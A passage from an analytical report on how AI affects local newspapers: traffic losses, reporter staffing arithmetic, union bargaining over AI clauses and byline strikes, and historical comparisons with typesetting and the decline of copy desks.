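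The extra stories also have to need reporters. In the formula used earlier for typesetters, L = kD / A, let D now be the number of articles and k the share that require new reporting. If a paper that publishes 100 reported stories adds 50 AI rewrites, D rises to 150, but k falls to two-thirds and kD is still 100. The paper wouldn't need another reporter, even if the rewrites were popular with readers.

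The comparison with the Linotype is least encouraging on this point, because more pages always required more typesetting, whereas a newspaper can now publish many more articles without doing any more reporting.

### Website traffic and paying readers

Newspaper websites show little sign of the demand that saved the printers. Medill found that monthly page views at the 100 largest papers fell by more than 45 per cent on average in the four years to 2025, and only 11 of the papers gained page views. Medill's 2026 survey found a 50 per cent drop in traffic to local newspapers' sites, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). The Japanese trade writer 久遠 (2026), in *米国のニュース砂漠、1年で26郡増加で238郡に 新聞170紙が閉鎖・統合*, says this drop also took place over four years, so the two falls overlap.

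Zach Metzger, who directs the survey, gave three causes for the earlier fall: traffic had been unusually high during the pandemic, Facebook had begun to show people less local news, and search engines had started to answer questions with AI (Bauder, 2025, *Some 50 million Americans live in places with either one or zero*). The pandemic probably explains less of the newer figure, which covers four years ending in 2026 and so starts after the worst of the pandemic.

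Data from the Pew Research Center suggest that Google's AI summaries reduced clicks on search results by about 8 per cent at most. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 15 per cent of visits to a Google page without an AI summary and 8 per cent of visits to one with a summary. About 18 per cent of their searches produced a summary. If the summaries caused the whole difference, they reduced the share of visits with a click from 15 per cent to about 13.7 per cent (0.82 × 15 + 0.18 × 8).

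That is far too little to explain a 45 per cent fall, though newspapers may have lost more than other sites. Google did not introduce the summaries widely in the United States until May 2024, when much of the four-year period was over. AI answers have spread since then, and some people ask a chatbot without searching at all, so AI probably accounts for a larger share of the losses now.

Medill reports that AI answers particularly hurt product reviews and "evergreen" articles, which stay useful for months or years. These had been among publishers' highest-earning articles. They are also easy for AI to write, since the information is often already online. So newspapers can now produce them more cheaply, but readers have less reason to visit a newspaper's site for them.

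The loss of traffic can outweigh the saving from AI. Suppose a reporter costs $40 an hour and a story takes 8 hours, so it costs $320. If it earns $400 from advertising, it makes a profit of $80. The AI from the earlier example cuts the time by a fifth, to 6.4 hours, which lowers the cost to $256. But if the story gets half as many visits and advertising rates stay the same, it earns $200 and loses $56.

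This exaggerates the problem if papers publish fewer stories than they used to, since each story then loses less of its traffic. It also leaves out subscriptions, which newspapers increasingly depend on. But fewer than one in five Americans pay for news, according to Pew surveys cited by the Local News Initiative. Industry analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall about 5 per cent in 2026, and the price of newsprint has risen nearly 18 per cent in a year. A publisher in that position is more likely to use AI to save money than to pay for a quarter more stories.

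People are still interested in local news. In a 2025 poll of Chicago-area residents, 85 per cent said they followed it at least once a week. In *The Medill Survey 2026*, Edgerly and Franklin (2026) again found strong interest there, and also distrust of news made by AI. They warn publishers against treating AI as an easy way to gather news more cheaply. Distrust could protect some journalists' jobs, but only if readers know which articles AI wrote, and newspapers rarely tell them.

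The Baltimore Banner shows that some people will pay for more reporting. The nonprofit news site started in 2022 and has 100 journalists and 82,000 paying subscribers, according to Rebuild Local News. That is 820 subscribers for each journalist, and the site has also had donations. Other places could copy the Banner, but probably not many small ones. At the same ratio, a county with 10,000 households would support two or three journalists even if one household in five subscribed.

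### Which parts of reporting still need people?

In the worked example, AI saves reporters time only on writing. That assumption is already too cautious, because AI agents can carry out a series of steps without further instructions. They can transcribe a streamed council meeting, read several hundred pages of agenda papers, compare a budget with last year's and email questions to officials.

If the hypothetical reporters spend another 30 per cent of their hours on such work, and AI removes two-thirds of that as well, it saves 40 per cent of their hours in total. The newspaper would then need to produce 67 per cent more stories to keep all 20 reporters busy, or it could produce the original 100 stories with 12 reporters.

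Which work remains for journalists depends less on the model's ability than on whether anyone has recorded the information. The minutes record a council's vote but not the argument in the car park that explains it, and the person who overheard that argument may only tell a reporter they have met before. An AI agent can phone people, but it can't make them trust it. The Cleveland reporter who sat at farmers' kitchen tables was doing this kind of work.

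Nota, an AI company, tried to supply local news to places that had lost it. It shut its news sites in 2026 after the journalism institute Poynter and the news site Axios found dozens of quotations, phrases and photographs copied from local journalists. A more careful company might have avoided the plagiarism, but it would still have needed somebody to collect the quotations.

McClatchy's September layoffs did not follow the simple plan one might expect from a publisher, which is to automate rewriting and routine coverage first and keep the reporters who know people. The cuts included two city hall reporters and the only Spanish-speaking reporter at the Tri-City Herald in Washington state. During the layoffs, Greg Farmer, McClatchy's vice president of local news, told staff that the company was investing in journalism that was "consequential and difficult to replicate".

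### Does the saved time go into reporting?

Publishers often argue that AI will free journalists to do more reporting. The invented newsroom shows this is possible, since the third choice gives every reporter an extra day a week. Cleveland.com's managers say their reporters have gained about that much time.

But the gain disappears if the publisher also cuts enough jobs. Before AI, the 20 reporters spent 70 per cent of their hours reporting and 30 per cent writing, so they did as much reporting as 14 people working on it full-time. If AI saves two-thirds of their writing time, each can spend 90 per cent of the week reporting. Sixteen reporters would then do the work of 14.4 full-time people, slightly more than before, but 15 would do the work of only 13.5. The publisher could therefore cut about 22 per cent of its reporters before readers got less reporting.

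McClatchy went well beyond that at the Idaho Statesman. On the same assumptions, the paper's 18 reporters had done as much reporting as 12.6 people reporting full-time. The remaining eight could do as much as 7.2, or 43 per cent less, and no more than eight even if AI did all of their writing.

The publishers' claim is harder to check nationally. Rebuild Local News and the media database company Muck Rack examined 4.2 million articles from the first three months of 2026. They found no education article that named a local community in 77 per cent of American counties, and no such health article in 76 per cent. There are no comparable figures from before newspapers adopted AI, so these figures can't show whether AI has helped or harmed coverage. If the saved time does go into reporting, later editions of the index should find fewer counties without such articles.

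## Can journalists bargain over AI as printers bargained over typesetting?

Journalists can bargain over AI, and many do, but so far they have gained more say over how publishers use it than protection for their jobs. CWA, the NewsGuild's parent union, counts 58 NewsGuild contracts with clauses that limit how an employer may use AI or require notice of its use. The stronger ones require publishers to announce new tools in advance, have a person check the tools' output, and remove reporters' bylines from it if they object. Even these fall well short of the lifetime job guarantee New York's printers won in 1974, which applied even if machines could do their work.

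### What the clauses require

At the end of June 2026, journalists at four Washington State papers and the Idaho Statesman ratified a contract with McClatchy that has an unusually long list of AI terms. Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) reports most of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's union approved a new contract in October, with 156 of the 160 voting members in favor (Perez-Castells, 2026, *Philadelphia Inquirer employees secure new union contract with raises and AI protections*). Politico, a political news site, accepted AI clauses in 2024. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes the clauses on notice and oversight, and Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* mentions the one on severance.

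| What the clause covers | Example |
|---|---|
| Notice and consultation | Politico must give 60 days' notice of AI tools that materially affect members' duties or could lead to layoffs, and must bargain over them. At the Inquirer, an AI committee set up with the union meets monthly. |
| Replacing staff | In Washington and Idaho, McClatchy may not use AI to replace staff, lower their pay or cut their hours. |
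| Human review | At the Inquirer, union members must help create any AI-generated content or otherwise verify it. |
| Bylines and likeness | Inquirer employees can have their names removed from AI-generated content, and the paper may not use AI to mimic them without their consent. |
| Discipline | McClatchy may not discipline Washington and Idaho journalists for a chatbot's mistakes. |
| Severance | Politico owes higher severance pay if a layoff is related to AI. |
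| Licensing income | The New York Times's union has demanded a share. |

Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that the Times's managers rejected or altered most of the union's AI proposals at a bargaining session on 27 April. A share of what publishers earn by letting AI companies use their articles would resemble the share of tape savings that printers won in 1963. It should be easier to calculate, because a licensing deal brings in a known sum, whereas publishers and printers could dispute how much a machine had saved.

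The rule on discipline matters because an editor may tell a reporter to use a tool that invents quotations. The Washington and Idaho contract also bars McClatchy from forcing members to rely on AI as a source of fact. Under the Idaho terms, the company can't force reporters to use AI at all, according to Boise State Public Radio's *After yearlong union bargaining, Idaho Statesman news team reaches deal* (2026).

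A union draft in Washington and Idaho said that people must direct and review any content "that is created by Generative AI". McClatchy crossed the sentence out and suggested putting "substantially" before "created", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026). The company could then have argued that an article a model had only rewritten from a reporter's original was not substantially created by AI, and so needed no human review. The union seems to have won this point, since the final contract requires human review of anything AI generates.

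McClatchy had already agreed in the draft that generative AI would not do newsgathering, "activities such as interviewing sources and submitting public records requests". The printers had jurisdiction clauses like this one. Their Nashville contract covered "all composing room work", which helped them little once the work left the composing room. The journalists' clause refers to activities instead of a place, so McClatchy couldn't avoid it by moving the work to another office. The clause also has some practical effect, because AI agents can now email officials and file requests.

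Mike Ananny and Jake Karr analysed union statements, contracts and the trade press for *How Media Unions Stabilize Technological Hype*, a study that Columbia Journalism Review summarised in 2025. They argue that such rules do more than defend jobs, because when unions negotiate over AI, journalists also "show what they think their work is". The newsgathering clause is a good example, since until recently a newspaper union had little reason to write down that interviewing people is a journalist's job. The study also found that many journalists thought their managers were keener on AI than they were themselves, and that secrecy about AI decisions had damaged their trust. This kind of evidence can show what unions want, but not whether the clauses work.

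### Layoffs that AI causes indirectly

Under the Sacramento Bee's contract, the introduction of AI cannot directly lead to layoffs. Ariane Lange, a reporter and union officer there, told Columbia Journalism Review (*McClatchy's post-layoff future*, 2026) that the word "directly" leaves a lot of wiggle room.

Suppose a paper with 20 reporters loses much of its advertising. It would need at least 16 reporters to fill its website without AI, but with a tool that rewrites their stories it can manage with 12, so it lays off eight. Four of them would have kept their jobs without the tool, but the company says, truthfully, that it made the cuts because it was short of money. To win a case, the union would have to prove what the managers would have done without the tool, and the managers hold most of the evidence.

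The Washington and Idaho contract should be easier to enforce because it also covers the work itself. AI can't do union work there without direct oversight from union journalists, according to The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026). If the Idaho Statesman published AI-written reports of council meetings without that oversight, the union could use the articles as evidence. Bryan Clark, a columnist the paper laid off in September, said the union would go to arbitration "very quickly" if that happened.

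But if the paper stops reporting on the council, AI has not replaced anyone. Ten of the Statesman's 22 union members lost their jobs about ten weeks after the union announced the contract, and the AI clauses did not prevent it.

The 1974 guarantee promised particular printers a job, whatever reason the publisher might have for wanting to cut it. ABC News's 2025 contract, which the Writers Guild of America East negotiated, also covers only current employees, but it protects them only from layoffs due to generative AI. To protect them from layoffs for other reasons, a union has to ask for general job security, which costs the employer much more.

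### Politico's two AI tools

A union that thinks an employer has broken its contract can file a formal complaint, called a grievance. If the two sides can't settle it, they usually go to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision both have agreed to accept.

Beginning in August 2024, Politico's union filed grievances over two AI tools. Live Summaries produced coverage of the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate, which appeared near the top of the homepage without human editing. According to Talking Biz News, the union complained that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars. The Capitol AI Report-Builder wrote 500-word policy reports for subscribers that cited journalists' articles, also without human editing.

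On 26 November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract in both cases. It had given the union no notice and no chance to bargain, and it had ignored the requirement for human oversight. He also wrote that AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

The ruling left the remedy open, so the two sides spent months negotiating one. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) reports that Politico agreed to close the Report-Builder and never to revive Live Summaries. The union announced no payment to its members.

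The arbitrator's remark about quality will probably become outdated quickly, since both tools used models from 2024. His finding on notice will last longer, because Politico would have broken that part of the contract even if the summaries had been flawless. The ruling doesn't bind other publishers because it covers only one company's contract, but arbitrators who see similar wording may well find it persuasive.

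The case also took fifteen months from the first grievances to the ruling, which came long after the convention and debate that Live Summaries had covered.

McClatchy's unions are relying on similar rules. Many of their contracts require notice of new technology, usually 30 days. Mills Rodrigo reports that the Sacramento Bee's newsroom learned of the content scaling agent only because an editor asked a reporter to look over an AI summary of the reporter's own story. Unions in Sacramento, Miami, Kansas City, Idaho and Washington State had filed grievances by the end of April 2026.

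The unions say that McClatchy failed to give notice of a major technological change, so the dispute may depend largely on whether the change counts as "major". On an internal page obtained by TheWrap, McClatchy compares the tool to a word processor. The company could use this comparison to argue that the change is not major, but the comparison is awkward because writing on screens ended the compositors' trade at newspapers.

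McClatchy kept using the tool after the unions complained. If these cases take as long as Politico's did, the unions will get rulings in the summer of 2027, almost a year after some of the people they represented lost their jobs.

A right to notice is also much weaker than the veto over new machines that New York's printers held from 1965. American labour law requires employers to bargain in good faith over many workplace changes, but it doesn't require either side to agree. A publisher that gives 60 days' notice and negotiates seriously can probably still introduce its tool.

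### The employers' case for flexibility

Publishers say they can't sensibly make promises about a technology that changes so fast. ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, has resisted writing explicit guarantees into its contract. "It's just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up," said Tyson Evans, its chief product and brand officer. Politico's managers made a similar point when they accepted the arbitrator's decision, telling staff that "we must adapt quickly" because technology companies were changing how people found news (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*).

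Most of these contracts last three years, and AI can change a lot in that time. A clause from 2023 would have been written with chatbots in mind, not agents that can read a whole budget and email the treasurer. Unions also find it hard to write rules for AI. Tony Winton of the News Media Guild, which represents journalists at the Associated Press, compared bargaining over it to nailing Jell-O to a wall. In Idaho, the union worried that a carelessly worded ban on fake images would also stop the paper from showing which streets a flood might reach. Clark said the union wanted to ban only pictures and videos that a reasonable viewer could mistake for real ones. The Inquirer's contract sets about the same limit.

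The difficulty of predicting what an AI tool will do is a stronger argument against banning particular uses than against requiring notice or consultation, since a publisher can promise to discuss a tool without knowing what it will do. Lisa Kresge of the University of California, Berkeley, who has compiled technology provisions from more than 500 union contracts, told the newsletter Technically that these provisions now often focus on process. Workers want notice of new systems, information about how they work and a formal role in discussing them.

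The argument is weakest where a publisher already follows the rule it refuses to sign. The New York Times's principles forbid newsroom use of generative AI without human guidance and review, but its managers don't want to put that in the contract. If they intend to keep the rule, they would give up only the freedom to change it without the union's consent. Journalists have some reason to worry about that freedom. In January 2026, Clark said of the AI policy on the Miami Herald's website, "They can change it anytime they like." The page was gone by April.

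### Withheld bylines

In a byline strike, journalists keep working but refuse to let the publisher print their names. On 27 March 2026, more than 30 journalists at the Sacramento Bee told managers that they would withhold their bylines from articles written by the content scaling agent, according to The Washington Times (2026). Their contract gave them the right to do so. Five days later, the paper's executive editor met the union and confirmed that the paper would not use their names.

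Journalists at other McClatchy papers made the same demand, and managers in many newsrooms accepted it, putting editors' names on the articles instead, along with a note about AI. The byline strikes quickly gave journalists control over the use of their names and gave readers a clearer label, but the company kept the tool and could still feed it the journalists' stories.

Kathy Vetter, the company's chief of staff for local news, said it would use reporters' names on AI articles wherever a contract didn't forbid it. She told staff at a training session that "to let AI have credit hurts my heart". Journalists at the Centre Daily Times, who had no union at the time, formed one soon afterwards. They ratified a first contract in less than four months, and it lets them withhold their names from AI-assisted stories without penalty.

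In Ohio, journalists at the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier began a 14-day byline strike on 28 October 2026, timed to include the November elections. They wanted USA Today Co. to pause DeeperDive, a chatbot that summarises the papers' coverage. The NewsGuild says that in October the chatbot had replaced a murder suspect's name with that of the reporter covering the case. The union had a contractual right to withhold bylines, but the decision to pause the chatbot was the company's, and it's not clear that the protest made a pause more likely.

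### Strikes over AI

The journalists in Washington and Idaho went on strike for one day on 26 May 2026 over pay and AI. McClatchy had repeatedly offered a 3 per cent signing bonus and a 2 per cent raise for one year. It made a new offer immediately after the strike, and the final contract included the AI clauses and raises of 7.2 to 15.5 per cent over three years.

The timing suggests that the strike worked, but it may not have been the only cause. A bargaining session was already due a couple of weeks later, according to West (2026) in *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*, and McClatchy had accepted the newsgathering clause months before.

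ProPublica's journalists struck for 24 hours in early April, after more than two years of negotiations. Their demands included a ban on AI-related layoffs. At the end of the month they still had no contract, and they had four more strike days in reserve. ProPublica had promised not to make digital replicas of its employees' work, a much smaller concession than a ban on layoffs.

In Italy, the main journalists' union called two strike days because publishers would not accept basic rules on AI. The Reuters Institute reports no concession from the publishers. The Italian action was on a different scale from the American ones because a national union faced the country's publishers, while ProPublica's journalists were bargaining with a single employer.

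Journalists have sometimes won protections against AI by threatening to strike. In July 2024, 92 per cent of the union members at Ziff Davis, an online publisher, pledged to strike on Amazon's Prime Day, when the company earns a lot of money. CWA (2026) credits the pledge with winning a ban on layoffs due to generative AI. Reuters journalists authorised a strike in November 2026 and then reached a tentative deal with AI guardrails and a 12 per cent pay rise, according to Editor and Publisher's *Reuters union averts strike with tentative contract*.

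### Can a strike still stop publication?

A printers' strike could leave a publisher with nothing to sell, and News International had to equip a secret plant at Wapping to publish without its printers. *Idaho Statesman journalists walk off the job*, in East Idaho News, reports that only managers remained in the Statesman's newsroom during the May strike at McClatchy. But a chain today can keep a news website going with a few editors, because it still has earlier articles, agency stories and copy from its other papers.

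A strike costs the publisher money only if the lost revenue exceeds the wages it saves:

xR > W,

where R is the day's usual revenue, x is the share of it that the strike destroys and W is the strikers' daily pay. Suppose a paper takes in $20,000 a day and pays its journalists $4,000. If a strike stops publication entirely, the paper loses $16,000 after saving the wages. If it costs the website only a tenth of its revenue, the paper loses $2,000, saves $4,000 and ends the day better off.

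Ziff Davis's journalists got around this by choosing a day when revenue was unusually high. If Prime Day brought in $100,000, losing a tenth would cost the publisher $10,000, or $6,000 after subtracting the wages it saved. Local papers have few such days, although an election might be one. Most of their subscribers have also paid in advance.

A long strike does more damage because old stories lose their value and subscribers eventually leave, but the damage may not be enough to make a publisher give in. Journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette struck for more than three years in a dispute that was not about AI, and the paper kept publishing. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *A Veteran of the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* (2026), 25 of them went back in November 2025 after a series of legal victories. AI makes it easier for a publisher to hold out, since a tool that rewrites articles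 can keep producing new ones during a strike. The Washington and Idaho contract would now forbid this at those five papers, at least if McClatchy used the tool without union oversight.

### Is there any money to share?

When printers bargained over typesetting, most publishers had local monopolies and could afford to pay to avoid labor disputes. In November 2026, McClatchy's executives told employees that local journalism was no longer a viable business model, according to Editor and Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. Falling traffic makes the claim believable, although a company has reasons to exaggerate its financial trouble to its staff.

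McClatchy may have conceded more on AI than on pay because it was short of money. The contract in Washington and Idaho raised the minimum salary for current employees to $52,000, which was less than the union wanted. Salish Current reports that this was the only demand McClatchy didn't meet. A higher salary costs the company money immediately, while a promise not to replace people with AI costs little if it can still lay them off for other reasons.

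A guarantee also depends on the employer that made it. In January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the Post-Gazette's appeal, so the paper had to restore its workers' old health plan. That month, the owners announced that they would close the paper. The Venetoulis Institute later took it over, and Columbia Journalism Review describes the strikers going to twenty-minute interviews, hoping to keep their jobs.

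Richer employers such as Reuters and the New York Times could afford more, but their journalists have less to offer in exchange than the printers had. The 1974 bargain was possible because publishers needed the union's permission to automate. Most publishers can now introduce AI without such permission, so they don't need to pay for it.

Politico was a partial exception. After the arbitrator ruled, its union could have offered to let the Report-Builder continue in exchange for money or job guarantees, much as small-town printers accepted a few cents an hour to stop resetting advertisements. Instead, the settlement shut the tool down. Journalists often care more about what a machine publishes than printers had reason to, which limits the bargains they will make.

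### Who controls the new tool?

Each new machine in the composing room needed an operator, and the printers' union claimed that job for its members. An editor operates the content scaling agent, but editors are often managers, whom the journalists' union doesn't represent. DeeperDive writes its summaries without an operator at the newspaper.

The Inquirer's union has come closest to the printers' claim. Its members include product engineers as well as journalists, and its contract requires that members take part in developing, training and maintaining AI tools. This resembles the promise of jurisdiction that the Newspaper Guild won at the New York Times in 1965.

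That promise proved valuable because reporters and editors spent all day at the new terminals. An AI tool needs far less labour. If a paper publishes 100 AI rewrites a week and a union member spends 15 minutes checking each, the checking takes 25 hours, which is less than one full-time job. A rule requiring human review therefore protects readers more than jobs. The printers' rule on resetting advertisements, by contrast, protected jobs by requiring work that nobody needed.

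### How many newsrooms have a union?

In New York the printers' union controlled the composing rooms of every major daily. Only about one in six American journalists belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew Research Center survey, though another 41 per cent said they would join one if they could.

Even organised newsrooms often bargain separately. McClatchy's 17 unionised papers belong to several regional guilds and can't negotiate as a coalition, although the company chooses its AI tools centrally. The contract in Washington and Idaho covered 52 members at five papers, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026). The September layoffs then removed about 40 per cent of the chain's NewsGuild members, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). Buyouts also weakened the printers' union by reducing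 its membership, but those printers were paid to leave and most chose to go.

Unions have found some ways around this. The Washington and Idaho guilds went on strike on the same day and got the same AI terms. Phillips (2026) reports in *News Guild of Maine Ratifies Historic, Expanded Contract* that nearly 200 workers at one owner's Maine papers now share a single contract. Previously, some had separate contracts and many had none.

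Clauses also spread by copying. Ziff Davis's 2024 contract, which Nieman Lab quotes, required AI content to be made "at the direction of and with the editorial review of human beings". The same words appeared in the Washington and Idaho draft more than a year later. When journalists at the Centre Daily Times won their first contract so quickly, one of the organisers thanked "the unions that came before us", according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Centre Daily Times Journalists Of Central Pennsylvania Win First Contract* (2026). Copying works for wording that employers have already accepted, but it's less likely to spread a costly job guarantee from a rich publisher to a poor one.

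### What is a byline worth?

Readers never knew who had set their newspaper, so printers could withhold only their labour. Reporters can also withhold their names, which have a value of their own. McClatchy argued for putting its reporters' names on AI articles, presumably because a named local journalist makes an article look more trustworthy.

The name also matters to reporters because they need their sources' trust. Lange covers traffic deaths in Sacramento and has to persuade grieving families to trust her. She told Columbia Journalism Review that she now also has to explain that her employer might feed their story to a chatbot.

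Reporters can withhold their bylines, but the publisher normally owns the articles and can still run them. How much the refusal hurts the publisher depends on whether readers care whose name is on an article. The early evidence is discouraging for journalists, since the content scaling agent's articles were among McClatchy's most popular in April 2026, the month the Bee's journalists got their names taken off. Some of those articles may have come from papers that still used reporters' names, so this isn't a clean test.

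Reporters who refuse to have their names put on AI articles can also be put at a disadvantage. Managers at the Idaho Statesman track page views, and journalists there feared that they would fall behind colleagues who agreed. Their new contract bans mandatory production quotas, which should help, because reporters can no longer miss a compulsory target by refusing.

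## Does automation make newspapers better or worse?

Editing on screens removed many of the typing mistakes from newspapers in the 1970s, and later helped publishers employ far fewer of the people who caught other kinds of mistakes. An American newspaper's summer supplement has since listed books that AI made up, but AI has also helped reporters find stories in records that nobody had time to read. Whether automation makes newspapers better or worse depends mostly on who checks the machine's work before publication, and publishers have often treated that checking as a cost to cut.

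### How to count mistakes

The oldest way to measure a newspaper's accuracy is to send published stories to the people quoted in them and ask what is wrong. Tillinghast, a journalism professor, compared five large studies of this kind, the earliest from the 1930s. Sources reported errors in 40 to 60 per cent of local stories, with three to six mistakes in every four stories overall. Between half and two-thirds of these were matters of judgement, such as omissions or distortions. That leaves roughly one to three factual mistakes in every four stories. Any machine should be compared with this human record instead of with perfection.

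Printed corrections are easier to count, but a newspaper corrects only the mistakes that somebody reports and an editor accepts. Scott Maier studied ten American dailies in 2007 and found that fewer than 2 per cent of the stories that sources considered factually wrong led to a correction.

Outside fact-checkers find fewer mistakes than sources do, because they can't know what a source said. When Russell and colleagues checked 100 human-written articles, they found false or unsupported claims in only five. Error rates from different methods therefore can't be compared, and counting errors before and after automation with the same method is more useful than any single figure.

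Researchers can also measure how much of an article is new, how many people and documents the reporter consulted, how much of the paper covers its own area, and whether readers trust it. Some of these measures can improve while others get worse. A McClatchy rewrite of a reporter's story might contain no mistakes, but it adds no new information.

### What editing on screens did to mistakes

Retyping a story could add mistakes, so newspapers that stopped retyping should have had fewer errors. *Effect of Electronic Editing on Error Rate of Newspaper* (1979), a study of a North Carolina newspaper, concluded that newspapers with fully integrated electronic editing had fewer errors in spelling, punctuation, sentence construction, hyphenation and typography than newspapers without it. But one newspaper is weak evidence for a claim about all newspapers. The list also leaves out factual errors, which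 readers and sources mind more than bad hyphenation.

The omission matters because the same change removed the proofreaders. They compared the typeset proof with the original copy, which was a good way to find the typesetter's mistakes. The comparison was poorly suited to finding the reporter's mistakes, since those were in the original too, but proofreaders did notice some of them.

Suppose the edited copy for one day's paper contains a mistakes and the typesetter adds t more. If proofreaders catch a share p of the journalists' mistakes and a share q of the typesetter's, the number that reaches readers is

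a(1 − p) + t(1 − q).

Without retyping or proofreaders, the only mistakes in the newspaper are the journalists' own, and all of them are printed. The newspaper ends up with fewer mistakes than before if the typesetting mistakes that proofreaders missed outnumbered the journalists' mistakes that they caught.

Suppose journalists make 20 mistakes (a) and the typesetter adds 100 (t), and proofreaders catch a quarter of the journalists' mistakes and nine-tenths of the typesetter's. Under the old system, the newspaper prints 25 mistakes, 15 by journalists and 10 by the typesetter. Under the new one, it prints 20, all by journalists. A study that counted spelling and hyphenation errors would correctly find an improvement. But the newspaper would now be less likely to correct a reporter's mistake about someone's name or job before publication.

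Compositors also read the stories they set. They were trained to follow the copy, errors included, but someone who types every word of a story about their own city may still ask about a street that doesn't exist. This check was an unplanned result of a production process in which every story passed through several people's hands before it reached the press.

### How page layout took editors' time

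The pagination systems of the 1980s and 1990s moved the composing room's last remaining job to the copy desk. For *Editor Meltdown*, Stepp (1993) visited newsrooms across the United States and heard copy editors complain that coding and pagination left too little time for polishing stories. Buck Ryan, a journalism professor, explained why: "The composing room was diminished, but those tasks remain." Somebody still had to make sure the lines at the top of the page were straight and each story fit to the last line.

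Building pages takes time away from editing. A hypothetical copy editor who handles 30 stories in an eight-hour shift has 16 minutes for each. If building pages took two of those hours, the editor would have 12 minutes per story, and the desk would need a third more editors to get back to 16 (480 ÷ 360 = 1.33). According to the American Journalism Review (AJR), many editors agreed that papers had not hired enough people to cover the new duties. No one could say how many editors a newsroom should have, which must have made the shortage harder to argue about.

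Two 1994 studies, John Russial's *Pagination and the Newsroom* and Underwood, Giffard and Stamm's *Computers and Editing*, concluded that page production took editors away from editing. The first treated this as a question of time, and the second described a "displacement effect". The findings make sense because a publisher that moves a task from printers to editors saves the printers' wages but uses editors' time, which no budget records.

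Copy editors were unhappy in these years, and pagination was only one reason. A 1989 report for the American Society of Newspaper Editors called them "disillusioned gatekeepers" (Poynter, 2002). They were less likely than staff in any other newsroom job to choose journalism again. In 1995 the society brought together copy editors from 21 dailies, and the following January 33 managers and desk leaders joined them to look for remedies. They grouped the complaints into five subjects: pagination, staffing, training, recognition and restructuring.

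Editors had also taken on more work unrelated to computers. Ryan mentioned that stories now needed a secondary headline and a highlighted quotation, and that at papers with separate editions for different suburbs, one 20-inch story had become four five-inch stories. Some longer-serving editors thought the results were good. Bob Spear, who had edited sports copy in South Carolina for nearly 30 years, told Stepp that the job was harder but that "papers in general are better edited than they ever have been". Faster transmission and portable computers brought more copy to his desk sooner. Noon found that many British journalists liked their new systems too, despite complaints about health and safety.

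These are opinions, and none of the people who held them had counted mistakes. Such a count would also miss some of what pagination improved. *Horseshoes, stylebooks, wheels, poles, and dummies* (2015), an essay on the tools of the copy desk, describes the 1920s to the 1970s as the years when copy editors quietly controlled a paper's content. Writers gained influence next, followed by designers from the late 1980s. A 1995 newspaper was probably easier to read and more attractive than a 1975 one, even if an editor had spent less time on each paragraph.

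### Fewer people read each story

The largest cuts to copy desks came after 2005. In Pew Research Center's 2008 survey, *The Changing Newsroom*, 42 per cent of newspapers said they had reduced the number of copy editors in the previous three years. *The Quality-Control Quandary* (Stepp, 2009) gives figures for three large papers.

| Copy desk | Before the cuts | Early 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Post-Dispatch | More than 40 | About 21 |
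| Baltimore Sun | About 54 | 34 |
| Washington Post, national and foreign news | 12 | 7 |

At the Washington Post, four people used to read a story normally: the editor who assigned it, a copy editor, the copy desk's supervisor and someone who looked at the page proof. By 2009, usually three did, and the supervisor often only glanced at it.

If each reader catches a share c of the mistakes still in a story, n readers leave

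e(1 − c)ⁿ

of the e mistakes it started with. When every reader catches half, four readers leave one mistake in sixteen and three leave one in eight, so the paper loses a quarter of its readers and prints twice as many mistakes. This probably exaggerates the effect. The fourth reader sees only what three others have missed, and those mistakes are the hard ones. But the last reader also catches the mistakes that matter most. John McIntyre, who ran the Baltimore Sun's copy desk, described a libellous article that had passed both a veteran reporter and an assigning editor before a copy editor stopped it.

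Lost revenue explains these cuts better than automation does. Newspapers' advertising revenue fell by 45 per cent between 2006 and 2012, according to The Journalist's Resource, and the Post-Dispatch's editors chose to protect reporters at the expense of the copy desk. Computers made that choice possible, and by 2009, 40 to 50 people at the Post-Dispatch could publish directly to its website, often from home and without a second reader. Russial's survey of 155 American papers, summarised by the Canadian Journalism Foundation, found that only about half always copy-edited their online stories and more than 15 per cent never did. A Linotype-era editor could not have skipped so many checks, because other people had to set the type.

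The Post-Dispatch's corrections fell as its copy desk shrank, from more than 800 a year between 2002 and 2005 to 771 in 2006 and 546 in 2008. An editor there attributed this partly to a smaller paper and partly to rules introduced in 2006 that made reporters verify more themselves, for example by rechecking the spelling of a name before ending an interview. The number of corrections depends on how many stories a paper prints, how many mistakes each contains, and what share of those mistakes the paper finds and corrects. If the Post-Dispatch printed a fifth fewer stories in 2008 than in 2006, its corrections per story would have fallen by only about 11 per cent. That could mean that reporters were more careful, or that fewer people were left to notice mistakes afterwards.

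### When the copy desk moved to another city

Pagination over a network also allowed a chain to edit and lay out several papers in one place. *Whom Kneads Kopy Ediotrs?* (Wilson, 2012) lists McClatchy, GateHouse, Gannett, Cox, Tribune and MediaNews among the companies that had merged or changed their copy desks. The Raleigh News & Observer shared a publishing centre in Charlotte, more than 200 kilometres away. The Denver Post abolished its copy-editing jobs and left the remaining staff to divide the work.

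Critics of these centres argued that a distant editor would not know local names and places. In a 2016 study summarised by the American Press Institute, Justin Martin and Ralph Martins tested this by counting the corrections that five newspapers printed in the year before and the year after they moved copy editing off-site. Four had moved the work to their parent companies, and the fifth, the Toronto Star, to an outside firm.

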